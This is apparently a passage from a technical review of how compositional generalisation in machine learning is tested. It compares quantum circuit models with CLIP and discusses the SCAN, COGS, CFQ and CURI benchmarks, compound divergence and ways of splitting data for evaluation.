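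In *Quantum Models with Multi-Stage Training for Compositional Concept Generalization*, Abbaszadeh, Moore and colleagues (2026) added a first stage in which the circuits learn the four nouns from images of single objects. That stage used 1,360 images for training, 400 for validation and 1,100 for testing. The best circuit that used CLIP vectors had 312 trainable parameters and scored 80.97%. A version of CLIP with 63,428,097 trainable parameters scored 91.00%.

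The second stage keeps the nouns fixed and trains only the relation. It used 440 images for training, 250 for validation and 400 for testing, with different combinations of shapes and relation in each set. The table shows the main results of both studies on unseen combinations. The 2025 scores come from the best of four random seeds, chosen by validation accuracy, and the 2026 scores are averages over five seeds.

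| Year | Model | Information about each image | Trainable parameters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Quantum circuit | Hand-written code, with noise | hundreds | 64.1% |
| 2025 | Quantum circuit | CLIP vector | hundreds | 50.3% |
| 2025 | CLIP, no further training | CLIP vector | none | 62.5% |
| 2025 | CLIP, fine-tuned | CLIP vector | tens of millions | 70.0% |
| 2026 | Quantum circuit | Hand-written code | 279 | 85.9% |
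| 2026 | Quantum circuit | Average vectors of its two shapes | 426 | 72.3% |
| 2026 | Quantum circuit | CLIP vector | 480 | 55.3% |
| 2026 | CLIP, fine-tuned | CLIP vector | 151,540,225 | 50.0% |

In the most striking comparison, the circuit scored 72.3% with 426 parameters and CLIP scored 50.0% with 151 million, but the two models received different information. Abbaszadeh and colleagues built the circuit's input for each image from the average CLIP vectors of its two shapes, computed from images of single objects. This input therefore specified which shapes were present, and presumably their order too, while CLIP had to extract both from the picture. When the circuit received the CLIP vector of the actual picture, its lead shrank to about five points, and both models scored close to chance.

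The parameter counts also leave out most of what the circuits depend on. As Abbaszadeh and colleagues point out, they cover only the parts that the researchers trained, not CLIP's image network, which produced the vectors for both kinds of model. CLIP's pretraining data may well have included a cube beside a cone, so the held-out combinations were certainly new only for the circuits that used the hand-written code. That code already specifies which shape is on which side, which makes the task much easier.

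It is also unclear how much of the result comes from the quantum circuits rather than the grammatical structure or two-stage training. In 2025, an ordinary model with a similar grammatical structure scored 100% in training but 0% in the test when it used CLIP vectors. With two options, a score of 0% means it always chose the wrong one, probably because it had learned which relation went with each pair of shapes in training and repeated it when the test required the opposite. The researchers trained the ordinary model and the circuits differently, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the quantum part either. Two-stage training alone seems to have made little difference, since a circuit trained in one stage on the CLIP vectors scored 53.1%, compared with 55.3% for two stages.

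The choice of held-out combinations may matter more than any of this. In 2026, the fine-tuned CLIP model scored 11.1% on the validation combinations and 50.0% on the test combinations, although neither set appeared in training. Abbaszadeh and colleagues attribute such differences to how hard the particular combinations are. Since scores on two sets of new combinations can differ by 39 points, a 22-point lead on one set could easily disappear on another. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* gives the use of a few improvised splits as one reason findings in this field have been inconsistent.

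The captions also need checking, because "cube left cone" and "cone right cube" describe the same picture and have the same hand-written code. The 24 captions therefore describe only 12 arrangements, and a strict split would keep both captions for an arrangement on the same side.

A fairer comparison would give every model the same image vectors, train each in two stages and repeat the test with several sets of held-out arrangements. It would also include an ordinary model with the same grammatical structure and a few hundred parameters, trained the same way as the circuits.

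## How context splits relate to benchmarks of compositional generalisation

When designers choose their own hold-outs, their scores are hard to compare with anyone else's. A shared benchmark avoids this by fixing the hold-out in advance. Four benchmarks, SCAN, COGS, CFQ and CURI, have shaped research on compositional generalisation, and each keeps something different out of training.

### What the four benchmarks withhold

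| Benchmark | Task | What occurs only in the test |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN (2018) | Turn a command such as "look opposite left twice" into a list of actions | In one version, "jump" within longer commands; in another, commands that need more than 22 actions |
| CFQ (2019) | Turn a question about films, people or companies into a database query | New combinations of query parts |
| COGS (2020) | Turn an English sentence into a logical formula | Familiar words in new grammatical roles, and familiar phrases in new positions |
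| CURI (2020) | Infer a rule from a few labelled scenes and apply it to other scenes | Rules that combine familiar properties in new ways, and some longer or partly unfamiliar rules |

SCAN's "jump" test is close to a context split. Its commands can be arranged in a grid, with verbs as rows and modifiers, such as "twice" or "opposite left", as columns. The training set fills the rows for "walk", "run" and "look", but in the "jump" row it includes only the cell with no modifier. Coverage holds and the layout is connected, so a learner that assumes each modifier acts the same way on every verb has all the information it needs.

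COGS has 21 types of test with 1,000 sentences each, according to *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022). Eighteen types are lexical, meaning that they take a word that appears only once in the standard training set and put it in a new role. The other three are structural. In one, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" are always objects in training, while a test sentence might use one as the subject, as in "The pizza in the oven burned".

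*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) tested small networks trained from scratch. They scored 96–99% on ordinary test sentences but only 16–35% on new combinations, where the standard deviation across random seeds was 6 to 8 points. Structural tests were harder than lexical ones.

A context split tests less than these benchmarks do. Every support message has the same two slots, so no test message is longer or more deeply nested than the training messages. Two of the structural tests in COGS use deeper nesting. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, treat these two as practically impossible, because the correct formulas contain variable names that never occur in training. *COGITAO* (2025), a framework for visual reasoning tasks, tests new combinations and longer sequences separately. Two of its tests resemble a context split because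 they use new pairs of familiar transformations. A third does not, because it uses sequences of three transformations after training on single ones and pairs.

In a context split, the model also predicts a label, while in SCAN, COGS and CFQ it predicts a sequence. A classifier that guesses between two labels will be right half the time, whereas a random sequence is almost never right. A low score on a sequence benchmark can also partly reflect the output format. Moisio and colleagues changed only the order of the terms in the formulas of SLOG, an extension of COGS, without affecting their meaning. In one type of question, the share of answers with too many question marks fell from 63.2% to 18.1%.

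### Maximum compound divergence

*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduced the CFQ dataset and a general method for building difficult splits. CFQ has 239,357 questions, each paired with a query for the public database Freebase.

The method treats each sample as a set of *atoms* combined into larger *compounds*. Suppose the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?". The test question "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" uses the same atoms (names, verbs and question patterns) in new compounds. In the full dataset, the atoms are the rules that generated the questions, and the compounds are groups of linked rule applications. A good split should keep atom frequencies similar in training and test but make the compounds as different as possible.

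Both comparisons use the Chernoff coefficient,

*C*(α) = Σ *p*ₖ^α × *q*ₖ^(1 − α),

where *p*ₖ is the share of item *k* in training and *q*ₖ is its share in the test. The coefficient is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no item in common. The divergences are

- atom divergence = 1 − *C*(0.5), calculated over atoms;
- compound divergence = 1 − *C*(0.1), calculated over compounds.

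With the lower value of α, whether a compound occurs in training matters more than how often it occurs. A compound with a 10% share in the test set adds 0.10 to the coefficient if its share in training is also 10%. If its training share is 1%, it adds 0.079 with α = 0.1 but only 0.032 with α = 0.5. If it is absent from training, it adds nothing at either value of α.

Large compounds contain smaller ones, so a simple count would include much of the same material twice. Keysers and colleagues therefore give a low weight to a compound that nearly always occurs inside the same larger one. Roughly, if this happens 90% of the time, the weight is 0.1.

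A greedy algorithm, which makes the best available choice at each step without looking ahead, then builds the split:

1. Set a target for each divergence and start with empty training and test sets.
2. Add a sample to one of the two sets, choosing the sample that keeps both divergences closest to their targets.
3. Alternate between the sets so that their sizes stay in the intended proportion.
4. Remove a sample at certain steps, to reduce the risk that early choices block a better split.

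The first sample is random, so repeated runs produce different splits. A *maximum compound divergence* (MCD) split is built to maximise compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. The table compares MCD splits with simpler ones.

| Split | CFQ, atoms | CFQ, compounds | SCAN, atoms | SCAN, compounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.047 |
| By output pattern | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.221 |
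| By output length | 0.033 | 0.176 | 0.034 | 0.437 |
| MCD (three splits) | 0.020 | 0.69–0.71 | 0.014–0.020 | 0.73–0.74 |

The split by output pattern is the closest to a context split. It puts all questions with the same query pattern in either the training data or the test data, much as the ATIS and SNIPS split held out whole sets of slot types. The compound divergence on CFQ is still only 0.008, because the smaller combinations inside the patterns occur in both the training and test data.

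Keysers and colleagues trained an LSTM (an older type of network for sequences), a transformer, and a Universal Transformer (a variant of the transformer) on random and MCD splits.

| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, MCD | SCAN, random | SCAN, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

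These scores are old, but the pattern across splits is still informative. On CFQ, compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, and differences in length for only 11–22%. The most common error was leaving out part of the query, such as the condition that someone "executive produced" a film.

However, the MCD splits do not remove differences in length. On CFQ, the correct outputs were 16–27% shorter on average in training than in the test set, so new combinations may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. A context split with fixed slots has this problem only if some contexts happen to have longer messages.

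### The divergences of the support data

For the support messages, we can treat each slot value as an atom and each whole context as a compound. The original hold-out has twelve training contexts, which contain 24 slot values. Each of the eight different values occurs three times, a share of 3/24 = 1/8. The four test contexts contain each value once, so its share is again 1/8. The coefficient for atoms is 8 × √(1/8 × 1/8) = 1, so the atom divergence is 0. No context occurs in both training and test, so every term in the coefficient for compounds is 0 and the compound divergence is 1.

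| Split of the support data | Atom divergence | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Sample split with eight messages from every context in training and two in the test | 0 | 0 |
| Original four held-out contexts | 0 | 1 |
| The same, but with severity 2 and deadline pressure 2 held out instead of severity 3 and deadline pressure 2 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Block of four contexts in which both scores are 2 or 3 | 0.42 | 1 |

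If whole contexts are treated as compounds, every context split has a compound divergence of 1. The atom divergence depends on how evenly the hold-out uses the slot values. In the block, the scores 2 and 3 in either slot each have a share of 1/12 in training and 1/4 in the test, so the coefficient is 4 × √(1/12 × 1/4), or about 0.58. Coverage still holds, but the test consists entirely of values that are rare in training. Of the 1,820 ways to hold out four contexts, only the 24 that take one cell from each row and column meet the limit of 0.02 on atom divergence.

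The support split's compound divergence of 1 does not mean it is harder than the MCD splits of CFQ, which have 0.7, because CFQ also counts smaller combinations as compounds. In the version of the support data with three slots, the mild hold-out keeps 16 whole contexts out of training, so its compound divergence is 1 if we count whole contexts. But it is 0 if we count pairs of values, because each of the 48 pairs has the same share in training and test. The strict hold-out, which also keeps out every pair in its four test contexts, has a compound divergence of 1 by either count. Designers who report this measure should therefore specify what they counted as a compound.

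### CURI's compositionality gap

*CURI* (Vedantam, Szlam and colleagues, 2020) tests few-shot learning of rules. In each task, a model gets 5 scenes that fit a rule and 20 that do not, then classifies further scenes. A rule might be that one object is blue and all the others are squares. The dataset has 14,929 rules, and every split except one keeps some of them out of training.

| CURI split | What is new in the test rules | Closest equivalent |
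|---|---|---|
| Instance | nothing, only the scenes are new | sample split |
| Intrinsic properties | pairs of colour and material, such as green and metal | context split |
| Extrinsic properties | pairs of colour and location | context split |
| Boolean operations | a colour with "and" or "or", such as green with "or" | context split |
| Counting | a property with a number, such as exactly three squares | context split |
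| Complexity | rules with more than ten symbols | longer sequences |
| Variable binding | colours or shapes that no training rule mentions | new values |

An eighth split divides the rules at random. In the binding splits, for instance, the colour yellow can appear in training scenes but never in a training rule, so coverage fails for the rules.

Vedantam and colleagues compare the difficulty of splits without relying on a particular network by calculating the scores of two ideal learners. Each learner starts with a list of rules, discards those that contradict the examples and combines the predictions of the rest, giving shorter rules more weight. The *strong oracle* has all the training and test rules on its list, while the *weak oracle* has only the training rules. The *compositionality gap* is the strong oracle's score on the test rules minus the weak oracle's.

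Suppose the training rules are "red" and "cube", and the new rule is "red and cube". The examples are a red cube, which satisfies the new rule, and a blue ball, which does not. Both training rules fit these examples, but they give different answers for a red ball and a blue cube, so the weak oracle has to guess on both. The strong oracle also includes "red and cube". If all three rules have equal weight, two of them reject the red ball and two reject the blue cube, so the strong oracle gets both right. Over the four kinds of object, the strong oracle scores 100% and the weak oracle 75%, a gap of 25 points.

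The instance split has a gap of zero because both oracles have the same list. The binding splits have the largest gaps. The gap depends on the examples as well as the rules. By the stricter of two measures, it was about 5.5 points smaller when the scenes that did not fit were random than when they were chosen to resemble the ones that did.

The oracles also help to interpret a network's score. When given symbolic descriptions of the scenes, the best networks generally scored above the weak oracle but well below the strong one. On the counting split, they scored below even the weak oracle. They also fell short of the oracles on the instance split, which contains no new rules, so part of their shortfall on the other splits must come from something other than the new rules.

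Calculating the gap requires a list of possible rules, which nobody has for most real tasks, but we can estimate it roughly for a small grid. Suppose the strong learner assumes an additive rule under which higher scores never make a message less urgent, and guesses where the training labels leave the answer open. It can determine three of the four answers on the original hold-out and two of the four on the revised one, so its expected scores are 87.5% and 75%. A lookup table that guesses on new contexts would average 50%, which makes the gaps 37.5 and 25 points. The revised hold-out is better at exposing shortcuts but leaves less room for a good learner to outperform memorisation.

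### Fair and unfair tasks in COGS

Some researchers argue that a test is unfair if the training data does not contain enough information to pass it. Moisio and colleagues trace this argument to a definition that Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2019. Under this definition, each sentence is broken into steps, and a lookup table stores every operation with the inputs it received in training. The training set is fair if the table has an entry for every step the test requires.

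By this definition, the lexical tests in COGS are fair and all three structural tests are unfair. "Hedgehog" has the same logical form as other simple nouns, so the step that handles subjects can treat it the same way. "The pizza in the oven" has a different form, which never appears as a subject in training.

In 2025, Jabbar and colleagues went further and called the test with "the pizza in the oven" ill-posed. They found that a lexical test became harder when the test word was used less like other words of its class in training, and that the structural test became easier when training included some sentences like those in the test. Pretrained language models, which had already been trained on such sentences, had no trouble with the structural test.

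Moisio and colleagues reply that these results show only that this structural test is harder than the lexical ones. They also point out that the 2019 paper first presented its condition as sufficient for fairness and later treated it as necessary. People can understand a long phrase as the subject of a sentence even if they have never encountered its structure in that position, so it is reasonable to test whether models can too.

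They attribute the low scores to a lack of *type diversity*, the number of different ways to build a phrase of a given type. COGS has about 400 nouns but only three ways to build a noun phrase: a name, a simple noun, or a noun followed by a phrase such as "on a mat". In the grid, the rows are kinds of noun phrase and the columns are subject and object. With so few rows, a network has little evidence that a kind of noun phrase that can fill one column can also fill the other.

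Moisio and colleagues added rows to the training data but never put the test structure itself in the subject position. Each line of the table includes the additions from the lines above it.

| Training data | Accuracy on the structural test |
|---|---|
| COGS with a revised formula format, enlarged to match the largest version below | 1.7% |
| + phrases such as "a dog eating a bone" as subjects | 6.2% |
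| + the same kind of phrase as objects | 16.8% |
| + adjectives | 26.0% |
| + relative clauses, such as "a mouse that walked" | 55.4% |
| + plurals | 69.3% |
| + verb tenses | 73.3% |
| + two artificial kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The first line shows that more sentences of the same kinds do not help. The small gain from verb tenses also fits the explanation, since tenses add no new kinds of noun phrase and the gain is well within the variation between seeds. The last step is less convincing because the artificial phrases have the form "the dog a2 a deck", which closely resembles "the dog on a deck", and their formulas are also similar. Part of the jump from 73.3% to 92.4% may come from this resemblance to the test structure.

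These results support keeping the structural test, because they show that a transformer can pass it without training on the answer. They do not show that the original training set was sufficient, so a benchmark that keeps the test should also vary the training data. That way, a low score is not automatically attributed to the type of network. *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization* (Zhou, Jiang and Bansal, 2023) likewise found that more complex training sets can improve generalisation to new combinations.

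Moisio and colleagues confirmed the effect on 120 versions of SCAN, training 14 networks on each. Accuracy on a held-out verb or structure rose from 0–3% to 60–90% as they added others of the same type, and structures were no harder than verbs. But adding items of a different type could reduce accuracy. With 90 extra verbs, adding 90 kinds of verb phrase lowered accuracy on "jump" from 93% to 76%, because the dataset stayed the same size, leaving fewer examples of each item.

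As of 2026, these benchmarks are still difficult for small transformers trained from scratch, but the difficulty depends heavily on the training data. On SLOG, the changes by Moisio and colleagues raised average accuracy only from 27.7% to 47.7%. High scores from large pretrained models would not settle whether those models generalise compositionally, since their pretraining data may include the same structures.

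The SCAN experiments also contradict Keysers and colleagues' conclusion that compound divergence captures the core difficulty of new combinations. Accuracy rose with compound divergence, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.96. Keysers and colleagues had increased the divergence by making the test less like the training data, whereas Moisio and colleagues left the test unchanged and added material to training. Adding training data can also raise the atom divergence of the support data. If the company adds a fifth severity level to training, with all four deadline pressures, the atom divergence of the original hold-out rises from 0 to 0.07, although the classifier now has more evidence about deadlines. Neither divergence can therefore measure difficulty when training sets differ in this way.

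### Blocks of an attribute grid

The study of more than 5,000 image models by Camposampiero and colleagues offers a simpler scale. Their *compositional similarity index*, *c*, is the minimum number of slot values that a test context shares with the most similar training context. With *s* slots, *c* = 0 allows entirely new values, *c* = *s* means the test contexts all appeared in training, and values in between test new combinations. With two slots, as in the support data, only *c* = 1 tests new combinations. With three slots, the strict hold-out has *c* = 1 and the mild one has *c* = 2. Earlier studies used values at both ends of this range, so their scores are not comparable.

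Their block-shaped hold-outs need only one trained model, but they use the slot values unevenly, which gave the block in the support data an atom divergence of 0.42. A hold-out that takes equally from every row and column is better for isolating the effect of new combinations, if the grid is small enough to arrange one.

A network can score low on these blocks even when the training data contains the information it needs. Camposampiero and colleagues modified ResNet-18, a standard image network, by giving each slot its own first layer and sharing the remaining layers. Accuracy on new combinations rose from 24.7% to 54.3% on CLEVR, a dataset of simple 3D scenes, and from 11.3% to 66.2% on I-RAVEN, a dataset of geometric figures. The change added 6–16% to the number of parameters. Using a separate network for each slot gave 54.0% on CLEVR and 76.1% on I-RAVEN, but added 300–600% to the number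 of parameters.

### Attributes across unrelated categories

Block-shaped hold-outs require a complete list of slots. *Not All Splits Are Equal* uses looser groupings for 1,854 everyday things, such as cats, strawberries and chairs. Linear probes predict 211 attributes of these things from the representations of pretrained image models. A probe that learns "has four legs" from dogs should also recognise it in chairs.

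The study compares five ways to divide the things into training and test sets. Each score is the F1 score minus the F1 expected from random guessing. The last column shows the correlation between a probe's success on an attribute and the share of that attribute's positive examples that come from a single broad category. A high correlation suggests that a probe for "has four legs" may be detecting mammals instead.

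| How the study grouped similar things | SigLIP | CLIP | Swin-V2 | DINOv3 | Correlation with broad category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grouping (random split) | 45.0 | 43.6 | 43.2 | 40.0 | 0.37 |
| Similar pairs named by a language model | 43.7 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 38.2 | 0.36 |
| Most similar representations | 42.8 | 40.9 | 39.2 | 36.9 | 0.36 |
| Clusters of representations | 39.9 | 38.6 | 34.3 | 34.3 | 0.12 |
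| 53 broad categories labelled by people | 32.1 | 33.2 | 25.1 | 27.1 | 0.06 |

The language model's pairs and groups covered only 12% of the things, so many similar ones still ended up on opposite sides of the split. Clustering covered everything and removed most of the correlation without human labels, but it may put Swin-V2 at a disadvantage because the clusters came from that model's representations. Swin-V2 lost 8.9 points between the random and clustered splits, while the other models lost 5 to 6. It also lost the most with the human categories, so the source of the clusters cannot be the only reason for its larger drop.

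A split that leaves whole categories out of training tests new values. Clustering is still useful when the data has no slot labels, because it can at least keep very similar samples on the same side of the split. It cannot guarantee coverage or show which combination a test sample contains.

### Different sequences with the same effect

A new combination can also have a familiar effect. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, the source of the earlier example of reversing a list twice, measures how much such cases inflate scores. Transformers received a sequence of operations and a six-letter string, and had to produce the resulting string. *Direct* models trained only on the final result, while *step-by-step* models also trained on the intermediate results.

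In one dataset, the operations were six random substitutions of letters, and no two sequences had the same effect. On random splits, direct models scored 0% on new sequences, even those with only two operations, while step-by-step models were almost perfect. Padding the sequences with an operation that does nothing made direct models almost perfect too, because the training and test sets now contained the same substitutions with the padding in different places.

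The second dataset used operations such as sorting letters and extracting vowels, which often produce the same result when applied in a different order. The researchers varied how many test sequences had an equivalent in training and how often two sequences had to produce the same output to count as equivalent.

| Agreement needed to count as equivalent | Direct models, no test sequence has an equivalent in training | Direct models, all test sequences have one |
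|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 4% | 70% |
| 50% of inputs | 28% | 84% |
| 95% of inputs | 84% | 91% |

With the 95% threshold, direct models scored 84% on a split that supposedly had no overlap, because many sequences that agreed on fewer inputs than the threshold required remained on both sides. A lenient audit can therefore make direct models appear to handle new combinations well.

The effect also appeared when Llama3-8B, a pretrained language model, predicted the output of computer programs from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Fine-tuning on some implementations of a function substantially improved its accuracy on other implementations of the same function, but improved its accuracy very little on functions left out of fine-tuning. Replacing the function names with random strings made no important difference. The real programs also differed in other ways, such as the libraries they used,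 so this evidence is weaker than that from the controlled experiments.

The paper recommends calling a test sequence new only if its overall effect is new. This definition does not directly fit a context split with two labels, because every held-out context shares its label with some training contexts, and removing all of those training contexts would leave only one class to train on. The practical safeguards are still to merge contexts that differ only in name and to compare the classifier with the vote of neighbours.
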